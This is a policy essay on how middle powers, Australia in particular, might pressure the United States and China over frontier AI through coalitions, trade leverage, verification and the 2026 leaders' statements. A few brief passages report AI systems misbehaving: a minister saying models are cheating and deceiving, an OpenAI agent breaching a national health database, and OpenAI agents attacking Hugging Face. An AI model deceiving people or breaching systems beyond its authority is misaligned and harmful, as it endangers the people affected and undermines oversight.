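An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, accepts a similar forecast but draws the opposite conclusion. It imagines the United States producing 99% of the world's output after superintelligence, and advises middle powers to help the Americans and bargain over the terms, since the United States needs them to beat China. The United Arab Emirates has already made such a bargain. According to Chatham House, it gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and a large investment in data centres.

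### What members would do

Coalition members would accept inspections and limits on AI development. The proposal suggests using Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft for these terms. Members would also strictly control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services.

Members would impose harsher penalties on an outsider that crossed specified red lines in AI research. They would tighten export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes, and finally cut the country off economically. The agreement would set the penalty for each red line in advance, so that outsiders knew what to expect and all members acted together. In extreme cases it would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and members could claim a right of self-defence. The legal objections to the use of force in MIRI's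 draft apply here too, and the attackers would be much weaker than their target.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, a country could sign to show that it was willing without provoking anyone. The population requirement is harder for rich democracies to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce more than a quarter of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people. They would need India, or several other large countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. The EU and India could meet both requirements by themselves, but because the threshold doesn't include chip production, they could end up confronting the superpowers without Taiwan's chip plants or South Korea's memory factories. The Montreal Protocol's threshold suited its purpose better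 because it was based on consumption of the chemicals that the treaty controlled.

Amadori and co-authors expect the coalition to grow because each new member increases the disadvantage of staying out. Eventually one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, leaving it to face the rest of the world alone. The superpower that is behind, at present China, would have the better reason to join first, since a halt would harm it less than losing the race. If China did join first, Washington might see the coalition as China's side in the contest and be less willing to follow.

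The plan also depends on starting early, because a government that expects superintelligence within two to five years may accept enormous economic losses for a chance to get it first. Amadori concedes this and would be surprised if the coalition formed early enough to avoid using any of its penalties. If economic measures did not stop the superpowers' programmes, Amadori hopes they would at least slow them while middle powers prepared a military deterrent.

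### Who would pay for the pressure

In a simple example, ten middle powers negotiate an agreement that takes effect when seven have joined. The agreement puts pressure on the superpowers, and the added safety is worth 4 units to each of the ten countries, whether or not they are members. The superpowers retaliate, and the members lose 21 units in total, shared equally. With seven members, each loses 3 and has a net gain of 1. A country outside the agreement keeps the full 4, so an eighth country stays out.

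Trade restrictions can solve this part of the problem, as in the earlier ten-state example. If each member's restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.5, an outsider facing seven members gets 0.5 but would get about 1.4 by joining. The eighth country therefore joins, as do the ninth and tenth, and each of the ten gets 1.9.

Members that act together share the blame, but Washington or Beijing could still direct all its retaliation at one of them. A member that had to bear the whole 21 would lose 17 by staying and only 0.5 by leaving, so it would leave. The threat alone might then be enough to make the next member leave. A superpower could also bribe members. In a coalition of seven, offering any one member slightly more than 1 would end the agreement. In a coalition of ten, the superpower would have to bribe four members, which would cost it about 6 if it approached them one after another.

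A reader of the proposal raised this objection online, arguing that the United States could press members separately and make early defection attractive. Amadori called it a good point that there had not been time to address in the first version, and suggested "very heavy penalties for defecting from the agreement". In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 16.5 to keep a country from leaving if it bore all the retaliation. A government that joined would therefore risk losing about 17 whether it later stayed or left. If enough members left despite the penalty, the agreement would lapse and nobody would remain to impose it.

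Compensation looks more promising. If the other nine members each paid the targeted country 2.1, it would bear only 2.1 itself, and all ten would still gain 1.9. But the money would have to be ready before the first punishment, and governments that had escaped punishment would have to pay. The EU gained some experience of this difficulty in 2021, when China blocked Lithuanian exports after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. The EU brought a case at the World Trade Organization but suspended it in 2024. Since 2023, EU law has also allowed the bloc to retaliate jointly against economic coercion.

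Amadori's other answer is that members would have to be deeply convinced of the danger. A government is hard to bribe if it believes that even a successful American superintelligence would end its country's independence. That is true, but it means the coalition depends on the same beliefs that would make a superpower treaty possible, and many more governments would have to hold them.

### What middle powers could withhold

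Middle powers control several things that AI developers need, but only a few of them could slow a developer much.

| What they control | Main holders | Likely effect of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and materials | Netherlands, Germany, Japan | Chip plants can't expand, and gradually run short of parts and chemicals |
| Chip plants | Taiwan, South Korea | Most new advanced chips stop within months, but existing ones keep working |
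| Minerals | Australia, Canada, Chile and others | Small, because buyers can stockpile or find other suppliers |
| Customers | EU, India, Japan, Britain | Less revenue and investment, with no direct effect on training |
| Researchers | India, Canada, Britain, France, Israel | Slow, because many already work in the United States |

A chip embargo would have the largest effect, but even that would not stop a leading laboratory. Suppose a developer's stock of chips doubles every year while better methods make each chip three times as productive, the rate that MIRI's draft assumes. Its effective computing power then grows sixfold a year. Without new chips, that computing power would still grow threefold a year, so two years of progress would take about three years and three months. The delay would be longer if researchers needed new chips to find better methods, and shorter if the developer had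 stockpiled chips.

The embargo would also weaken over time. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concludes that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme, but that superpowers would probably build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". Taiwan's TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona. The partial coalition that MIRI describes would also control access to cloud computing, but middle powers have little of it. The countries with the most valuable assets would lose their best customers. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls using this leverage "economically suicidal", although he thinks desperate governments might try it.

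Minerals would probably give middle powers less leverage than the popularity of the idea suggests. The Lowy Institute counts Australia's minerals and renewable energy among the assets that could give the country influence over AI. China won concessions from Washington in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports, but it refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Most middle powers with large deposits still send much of what they mine abroad for processing.

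Even if middle powers can't stop developers, they might change how developers behave by controlling access to customers. Franklin (2026) recommends that middle powers require safety reporting from every laboratory that sells in their markets, while working with China on emergency procedures. Members would have to do far less than under an embargo. Franklin admits that the United States is the weak point, and hopes that agreement with China would strengthen Americans who favour caution, perhaps under a later president.

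Experts disagree about whether European rules affect AI models sold elsewhere. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Others reply that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety measures in the model itself, and that building a separate model for each market would cost too much. Leicht doubts that the EU could enforce any rule that seriously burdened an American developer, because the company could ask its government for help.

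### The Mythos cut-off

Middle powers also depend on the superpowers' AI, as they discovered on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

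The government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and could also be found by other public models.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. It had already let some users back in. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes them as a select group of government-approved organisations, and Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) identifies them as American cybersecurity firms. In return for the release, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

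The cut-off quickly led foreign politicians to call for less dependence on American AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that countries would be at fault if they didn't "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for European independence in AI from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders. The EU's plan to rely less on foreign technology, however, had started earlier that month, before the cut-off, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes.

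Leicht called the episode a "red herring" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, a week after the order. He pointed out that American customers had lost the models too, so foreigners were no worse off than anyone else. That fairly describes the first two weeks, but the order named only foreigners, and American firms were the first to regain access. The case is good evidence that Washington can cut off foreign users within hours, but weaker evidence that it would do so for long while Americans kept the same models.

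This power would threaten the proposed coalition less than one might expect, because members would already have restricted imports of AI services from non-members, and Washington could not take away much more. But each member would be imposing on itself something like the loss that alarmed it in June, and for much longer than 18 days.

### Bargaining instead

Leicht complains more broadly that AI safety advocates treat middle powers as a means of influencing the United States and China. He credits the coalition proposal, which he attributes to the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, with an honest account of how much pressure that would take. But he rejects it as an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps and great rewards for defection", and doubts that governments with such different politics would ever accept it. He adds that such plans do harm by leading Americans to see safety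 as something foreigners want to impose on them, and by reducing advocates' influence at home, because they ask overstretched governments to put a global mission ahead of their own interests.

Leicht would have advocates help these countries with problems that their governments already recognise, such as defending against AI-assisted crime and keeping an income when American software replaces local workers. This includes helping them get access to the best models. He suggests that a country offer an AI company a site where it can have a large data centre running within about two years, in return for access to the same models that American customers get. He prefers deals with companies to deals with Washington because the United States can add unrelated demands, as it did in December 2025 when it brought up food standards while negotiating a technology agreement with Britain. A company with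 expensive data centres abroad would also have a reason to lobby against export controls.

The June order suggests that this protection has limits. Anthropic had foreign customers to protect and disagreed with the government in public, yet it switched the models off the same day. A data centre abroad might give a company more leverage in a commercial dispute, but probably not when the government invokes national security. Leicht accepts that middle powers would be secure only with a frontier model of their own, and estimates that a joint one would cost about $500 billion over four years. He doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share, and expects the United States to try to stop the project. A joint model would also add another competitor to the AI race.

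Leicht and the coalition's supporters disagree mainly about what counts as a national interest. If superintelligence is near and likely to end in catastrophe or foreign domination, preventing it is in Canada's interest as much as anyone's, and a data centre deal is a poor substitute. Leicht replies that nobody has got very far in persuading governments of this. He is right so far, but that failure is better evidence of what governments believe than of how great the danger is.

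### The discussion in Ottawa

Four days after the Mythos order, policy advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the second International AI Safety Report. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes the meeting. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the report, opened the discussion by video. He said countries like Canada could gain a lot from AI but also lose a lot if others used it unsafely or to dominate them economically. He said Canada and its allies should keep working towards safer AI.

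The other participants spoke on condition of anonymity. Several wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to create their own authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One advocate, who had recently visited California, said worried employees of the leading laboratories wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". A policy adviser doubted Canada's influence, saying that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition first.

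Nobody at the meeting could commit a government, and the audience was probably more sympathetic than most cabinets would be. In a speech at Davos in January, Carney had called on middle powers to work together, but one participant complained that little had followed. In the same week as the meeting, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called at the G7 summit for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

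### What twenty jurisdictions have legislated

Middle powers have been more active at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. By published estimates, no developer based in these jurisdictions, including France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

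The researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, not news reports or summaries. They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded where they found none, and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction. The survey covers documents published by 30 July 2026.

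| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Laws, guidance documents, strategies and bills in scope | 101 |
| Of these, documents that define general-purpose AI or a similar class | 42 |
| Share of provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Jurisdictions active on at least three of the four subjects | 16 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision on every subject | 5 |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU with a binding duty on developers to have models tested | 0 |

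Only the EU has economy-wide binding law on all four subjects. South Korea also requires AI companies to assess and manage risks. Japan and Kenya address all four subjects but have no binding law on them, Chile and Nigeria have only proposals, and South Africa has nothing in scope. Countries ban uses of AI nearly four times as often as they ban capabilities, so the authorities usually have to wait until somebody misuses a model before they can intervene. Almost none of the bodies that test models can act on what they find.

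These results may not hold for other middle powers, because Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately. They built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well. They left out defence and national security, and did not examine whether anyone obeys or enforces the rules.

Even so, the survey gives little sign that these governments are ready to confront a superpower. Most have not yet placed binding duties on the companies that build the models, even on paper. Schwab and colleagues think that middle powers acting individually cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories but could build the machinery such treaties would need. They could start by giving their testing bodies legal powers, which each country could do without first reaching an agreement with others.

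## The proposed Canberra Agreement and Australia's position

No draft of a "Canberra Agreement" on AI appears to have been published. But Australia has convened arms control talks since the 1980s, and its government now wants to help write the rules for AI. Australia has no frontier AI developer to restrain, so any agreement it convened would have to change what the United States and China do.

### Australia's record as a convener

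In 1984, UN investigators found evidence of chemical attacks on Iranian troops. Iraq had carried out the attacks and had bought many of the ingredients from ordinary chemical companies abroad. Several governments then restricted exports of these chemicals, but their lists differed, so a buyer who failed in one country could try the next. Australia proposed a meeting to align the lists, and 15 states attended it in Brussels in June 1985. They became the Australia Group, which now consists of 42 states and the EU. The United States is a member, but China and Russia are not.

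The Australia Group has no treaty. Its members agree by consensus which chemicals, biological agents and equipment to control, and each then applies its own export law. If one member refuses a sale, the others consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This deals with a free-rider problem among exporters, because a government achieves little by refusing an order that another exporter then fills. The group probably made chemical weapons slower and more expensive to build, though nobody can say by how much. Despite the controls, Syria had about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material to declare in 2013.

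Australia helped with the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly near the end of the negotiations. In 1989 it brought governments and chemical companies together at a conference in Canberra, which was useful because the companies would have to admit inspectors. In March 1992, when the draft still contained many disputed passages, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete model text with a compromise on each of them. The negotiators did not adopt it as it stood, but it showed them that a finished treaty was within reach, and they agreed on a text that September. By then the two largest owners of chemical weapons wanted a deal. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped an American demand to keep some until every capable state had joined.

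Paul Keating, then Australia's prime minister, set up the Canberra Commission in 1995 to propose steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. Its 17 members included Robert McNamara, a former American defence secretary, and Lee Butler, a general who had commanded America's nuclear forces. In August 1996 they recommended that nuclear states take their weapons off alert, store warheads apart from missiles and promise never to use them first. Keating had lost an election by then, and his successor sent the report to the UN but did little to promote it. Some of the ideas appeared in later diplomatic texts, but no nuclear-armed state adopted the programme.

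Australia had more success that year with a ban on nuclear tests. The negotiators in Geneva worked by consensus, which allowed India to block the text. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* describes how Australia broke the deadlock by taking the draft directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. India is one of them and has never signed, so it can still keep the treaty from taking effect. The United States and China are also on the list, and have signed but not ratified. Even so, in the quarter-century after 1998 only North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

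Drafting a treaty and hosting talks are public goods, since any state can use a good text regardless of who wrote it. But they cost so little that one state can provide them alone, which is the first of Olson's two exceptions. Australia, for example, has chaired the Australia Group and run its secretariat for four decades. Restraint is a far greater burden, and a convener can't bear it for the great powers. A country like Australia could help a good deal if both superpowers already want to hold back and need a text and a way to check on each other, but a better draft won't persuade a superpower that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely.

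The Australia Group could itself take on a small part of the AI problem. According to The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response*, the group's members have already discussed AI that could help people make weapons as well as medicines. Export lists might work for specialised software that designs toxic molecules, but they would be much less useful against a general-purpose model that anyone can download.

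### Australian AI policy since 2025

Australia was slow to set up an AI safety institute. In 2025 The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* criticised it for being the only signatory of the 2024 Seoul Declaration that had not yet done so. The government announced an institute at the end of that year, with A$29.9 million over four years. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, puts its annual budget at A$7.5 million, compared with A$11 million for Canada's institute and A$132 million for Britain's. The Australian institute can advise and test, but it has no AI-specific law to support it.

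The government then signed a series of memoranda. The first, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), is dated 5 March and links the two countries' institutes. Australia also has a memorandum with Britain and a three-way one with Canada and India. The department lists AI risks among the subjects for the three countries' joint working group.

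On 1 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Canberra to sign a memorandum with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. The company agreed to share what it learns about AI's capabilities and risks and take part in safety evaluations with the Australian institute, according to Michael West Media's *'Better world'* (2026). It also agreed to support the local AI sector, the Shepparton News reports.

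In July ministers sounded both welcoming and alarmed about AI. Anadolu Agency's *We should not treat AI as a threat* (2026) reports that Albanese announced standards that would require data centres to limit their water use and supply or underwrite their own power. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) quotes his assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, warning the same week that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Charlton described the safety institute as a national testing capability.

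While abroad in September, Albanese said that middle powers had an essential part to play in reducing AI risks and urged the United States and China to cooperate (Nacer, 2026, *Albanese appelle les puissances moyennes à encadrer l'IA*). Days later, he and more than twenty other leaders signed a joint statement (AAP, 2026, *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion*).

The largest change came in November. The government promised tougher rules after Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a database of the national health system, according to Reuters' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge* (2026). Developers would have to report breaches and let independent evaluators test their models. Xinhua's *AI transforming foundations of global power* (2026) adds that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. The government plans to pass the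 law in 2027. If it passes, Australia will have gone further than most middle powers.

On 24 November the foreign minister, Penny Wong, gave a foreign policy speech to the Senate in which she named AI as one of six forces changing the world. She wanted to ensure that the race to build frontier AI did not reward "speed over prudence". She recalled Australia's work on non-proliferation and online safety and said of AI, "we intend to do it again" (Information Age, *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*, 2026). Her stated aims were to build trust between countries, cooperate when things go wrong and match the world's response to the power of the technology, all of which a government could pursue without asking anyone to stop training a model.

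### The campaign for an Australian lead

The Australian branch of PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants the government to promote a treaty that would pause the development of AI smarter than humans until there is a credible plan to make it safe. In September 2025 it petitioned the House of Representatives to support such a treaty and to require independent safety tests for all future frontier systems. The petition was open for 30 days and collected 168 signatures. The minister responded officially, but policy since then has been much closer to the request for safety tests than to the request for a pause.

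Although few people have signed, many more Australians may agree. The *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, which also calls for a global treaty to cap AI capabilities, reports that 94% of Australians think their country should lead on AI governance. But agreeing with a survey question takes no effort, and politicians look for signs that people care enough to act. The campaign has done somewhat better with politicians themselves. Five signed a public statement against building superintelligence after the campaign's volunteers sent emails and raised the subject at a public meeting.

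PauseAI also quotes Alan Finkel, Australia's chief scientist from 2016 to 2020. Finkel asked who would show leadership in negotiating an AI non-proliferation treaty and called it a collective responsibility, "certainly one to which Australia could contribute". Contributing is a more modest role than leading, and it fairly describes what Australia did for the chemical weapons treaty.

The campaign cites the 1987 ozone agreement and the 1982 ban on commercial whaling as precedents. Whaling shows both the promise and the limits of a middle power's activism, because Australia achieved much of what it wanted but could not keep Japan in the treaty. Australia had closed its last whaling station in 1978, so it gave up nothing by supporting the ban, just as it would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence. Japan continued to hunt in the Antarctic under an exemption for scientific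 research, so Australia took it to the International Court of Justice and won in 2014. In 2019 Japan left the whaling convention and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters, though it ended its hunts in the Antarctic.

Other proposals are less ambitious. In May 2026 the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, brought experts together with the deputy prime minister and two other ministers at Parliament House. The foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* suggests that Australia lead on AI governance in the Indo-Pacific and endorse the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Australia helped negotiate that treaty, so it can sign without an invitation. Signing would be an easy way for the government to show that it meant what Wong said. A commentary from the Lowy Institute goes further and recommends a comprehensive treaty that would also share the windfall from AI, which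 might interest poorer countries that have little reason to fear losing a race.

### Drafting rules that others have reason to keep

Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University in Melbourne, thinks middle powers can write rules for AI but can't enforce a pause. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir argues that a conditional pause asks each great power to give up an advantage today without being able to verify that its rival is doing the same. American chip controls didn't stop China from making advanced chips. Within a year of Washington tightening the controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing such chips for a Huawei phone.

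Amir proposes that Australia draft two restraints that each state would benefit from observing, whatever its rivals do. One would require a human to authorise any use of lethal force, with enough time and information to decide. Amir reasons that a military whose own systems can escalate without permission endangers itself first. The other is a direct line between the great powers for crises in which an automated system raises an alarm. As a middle power, Australia would supply neutral wording that neither side would accept from the other.

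Both rules depend to some extent on what the other side does, so they don't quite fit Amir's description. A direct line needs someone at both ends, and a commander may be tempted to remove the human if the enemy's drones react faster without one. States would hardly need a treaty if they did best by following the rules regardless of their rivals. Because the rules do depend on rivals, including them in a treaty is probably more useful, and a convener has something worthwhile to do. Neither rule would slow the development of frontier AI.

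Amir is more pessimistic in *The Wedding Photo in Beijing*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, about President Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Shortly before the summit, the United States had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Beijing then discouraged the purchases, and none of the chips had shipped. The two governments were using export licences and official guidance to decide who could train large models, and Australia had no say. Amir argues that principles and safety standards have influence in forums where the rules are still open, but much less where governments set the rules by licensing chips.

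This describes the chip trade well but is probably too pessimistic about treaties. The superpowers also reached a bilateral agreement on their chemical weapons stocks in 1990, but they still used Australia's draft two years later. Amir proposes a coalition with Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore, which could buy computing power jointly or negotiate a common position on chip exports. Those partners have the assets that could put pressure on a superpower, so Australia would contribute mainly diplomacy. Canada could offer the same, and some experts have already proposed that it lead such a group.

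### Australia as an inspector

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that Australia specialise in verification. An inspector whose country has frontier laboratories might be lenient with them, or use a visit to copy a rival's methods. Australia has no such laboratories to protect. It also has experience from hosting 21 monitoring facilities for the nuclear test ban, the third most of any country. These facilities monitor the ground, sea and air for explosions and check for radioactive particles.

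One office already handles Australia's nuclear and chemical verification, and the AI Safety Institute has contacts with developers and foreign institutes. Neither has the job of verifying an AI agreement. The Lowy article recommends a research programme run by both, with experiments in some of Australia's 160 data centres. Early results suggest that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. Another 90 data centres are in development, and engineers could install measuring equipment in them during construction, which is easier than adding it afterwards.

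This would be a useful contribution to an assurance game, because the tools would work for any treaty that limits training, including one that Australia had no part in writing. The comparison with nuclear tests is imperfect, though, because Australia's monitoring stations matter for their coverage of oceans and Antarctic territory where few other countries could host them. The AI training that most needs watching takes place in the United States and China, and Australia's location doesn't help it monitor either country. Australia could test the instruments, but both superpowers would still have to let someone install them.

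China might also object to Australian inspectors. Australia belongs to AUKUS, a defence pact with the United States and Britain, and hosts Pine Gap, an intelligence base run jointly with the Americans. Australia also signed a US-led agreement on AI supply chains a week before Wong's speech. The Lowy Institute's *Hug and hope is still Australia's alliance mantra* criticises the speech for mostly restating the assumption that the American ally will carry the load. The Lowy proposal accepts that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally, and would have Australia work within a multilateral body. That seems right, and the same concern applies to convening. Switzerland or Singapore could issue the same invitation and face less suspicion from Beijing.

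### Securing access to American models

In a report for the United States Studies Centre, Hannah Merchant argues that Canberra's priority should instead be to make Australia's dependence on the United States as safe as possible, because Australia can't build frontier models and for security reasons can't rely on Chinese ones. She thinks it should seek the same models that Americans get, at the same time, and enough computing power within Australia to run them for sensitive work. Foreign users were cut off from Anthropic's models in June, which showed that Washington was able and willing to restrict access.

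Australia would negotiate with the US government, the leading developers and the cloud companies. It would ask Washington to exempt it from export controls on AI models, as it already has licence-free defence trade under AUKUS. Merchant considers it incoherent for such a close ally to threaten to withhold its assets, because they are valuable only as part of the alliance. Australia would instead try to become so useful that excluding it would hurt the United States. None of the three assets Merchant examines gives Australia enough leverage yet.

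| Asset | Why the United States might value it | What Australia would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Processed minerals | China produces about 98% of the world's gallium, which chipmakers need | Build a second gallium refinery |
| Sites for training AI models | A grid connection in Virginia can take four to seven years | Attract training centres before Canada or another ally does |
| Security testing of models | Australia shares intelligence with the United States and has strong cyber agencies | Narrow its safety institute's work to national security |

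The June order applied to every foreigner, so it covered Australians despite decades of defence cooperation. Merchant can reply that Australia had not yet negotiated an exemption. Even with an exemption, Australia could face unrelated demands, as Britain did over its technology deal.

Australia's aims of gaining privileged access from Washington and convening treaty talks are also in tension. Merchant wants the safety institute to concentrate on intelligence about adversaries' capabilities, chiefly for the benefit of the United States and its closest allies, but Chinese officials would not then accept it as an impartial inspector. A government that has just asked Washington for access will also hesitate to invite other countries to restrain American companies. Australia can probably pursue both aims for a while, since drafting and research cost little, but a serious dispute over a treaty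 would force it to choose between them.

### Do American data centres strengthen Canberra's hand?

American cloud companies own or operate most of the new data centres in Australia. Participants in the Minderoo roundtable thought these centres could give Australia control if it had the right laws and contracts. The government could reserve computing power for Australian researchers and set safety standards for the companies. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* adds that Australia can put conditions on access to its customers, as it has with social media, and that companies would find it harder to ignore a bloc of countries than Australia alone.

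In 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week over a law that would make it pay publishers, and restored the news after the government amended the law. Australians would find it much harder to manage without AI models that their hospitals and banks had come to rely on than without news on Facebook.

Merchant warns that a data centre on Australian soil doesn't give Australia control over it. The companies own the chips and run the cloud services, and the US government can give orders to American companies wherever their machines are. The Australian government has chosen Amazon to run its cloud for top-secret data, with no alternative if relations worsen. Australia's home affairs minister and the head of its domestic intelligence agency have also raised concerns that foreign states could use local data centres to interfere in the country.

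Australia gains bargaining power once a company has built a data centre there. Before construction, the company can invest in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand instead, so Australia can't ask for too much. Afterwards, the company has billions of dollars tied up in Australian buildings and power lines, and the government can tighten the rules with less fear that it will leave. That advantage lasts only as long as the chips in the data centre remain competitive. The company can decline to replace them, and Washington could forbid it from doing so.

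The use of the data centres matters a great deal for a treaty. Centres that only run finished models for users would give Australia little influence over the development of frontier AI. If American companies trained their best models in Australia, a treaty on large training runs would need Australia's cooperation, and Australia would have activity on its own soil to restrict. But it would also have construction jobs and tax revenue at stake, and could no longer present itself as an inspector without conflicts of interest. Merchant observes that the United States would have to be confident that Australia would never use its jurisdiction against American interests. To get the training centres on those terms, Australia would have to promise not to use the leverage that hosting them gave it.

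Hosting data centres therefore gives Canberra more leverage in bargaining over access but weakens its claim to be neutral. It could also help a treaty if Australia made inspection equipment a condition of planning permission before companies started to build. An American company might accept a meter that showed when it was training a large model, particularly if it revealed nothing about the model itself. Australia may have little time to set such conditions. On 20 November 2026 Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, and a company that already faces a tax for building in Australia will be less willing to accept Australian conditions as well.

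## What governments signed in 2026: the September leaders' statement and the Paris Call

Governments have held summits on AI since November 2023, when 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in Britain. All of them, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that put innovation and inclusion alongside safety, and sixteen companies made their own safety commitments. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on opportunity. China and 57 other countries signed its declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). A commentary from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, described this as the end of the "Bletchley AI safety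 narrative". In New Delhi in February 2026, more than eighty countries, again including the United States and China, signed a declaration mainly about spreading AI's benefits. Safety returned to the centre of diplomacy that summer, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and leaders signed two texts on safety in the autumn.

### The leaders' statement

On 21 September 2026, as governments gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, 22 leaders published a short statement titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They came from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Eleven of the countries are European, including Norway, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others are Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.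 The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

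The leaders promised none of this. Their statement sets no common rule, deadline or penalty, and it leaves "serious" incidents, "sufficient" access and capability thresholds undefined. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because a company can't make a test mandatory for its rivals. Only governments can do that, and the leaders did not promise to pass such a law, although Australia's government promised one two months later.

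The signatories also gave up little by signing. None of the 20 countries is home to a leading frontier developer, so they were mostly asking other countries' companies to hold back. Some may have had a further reason to sign. AAP reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was using his country's work on AI risks in its campaign for a seat on the UN Security Council in 2029 and 2030. The seat would be a selective incentive in Olson's sense, though not a strong one, because two seats are available and Finland is the only other declared candidate.

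The proposed institution is the most useful part of the statement, because a body that met whenever AI crossed a capability threshold would suit the technology better than a review every five years. But the great powers would have to attend. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the United States and China to agree on a pact like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also quotes President Trump's view that "Whoever wins AI, wins." In the opening section's model, a leader who values winning that highly will race even at a considerable risk of catastrophe.

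### What the Paris Call contains

On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About fifty people took part, many by video. The Call's only connection with the Paris climate agreement is the city. The official copies differ slightly on who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

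Nine companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. The Canadian list also has the Japanese developer Sakana AI and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The declaration is still open to new signatures.

Five of the nine states that signed the Paris Call had also signed the September statement, and 24 states signed at least one of the two texts. Australia and Germany signed the September statement but not the Paris Call.

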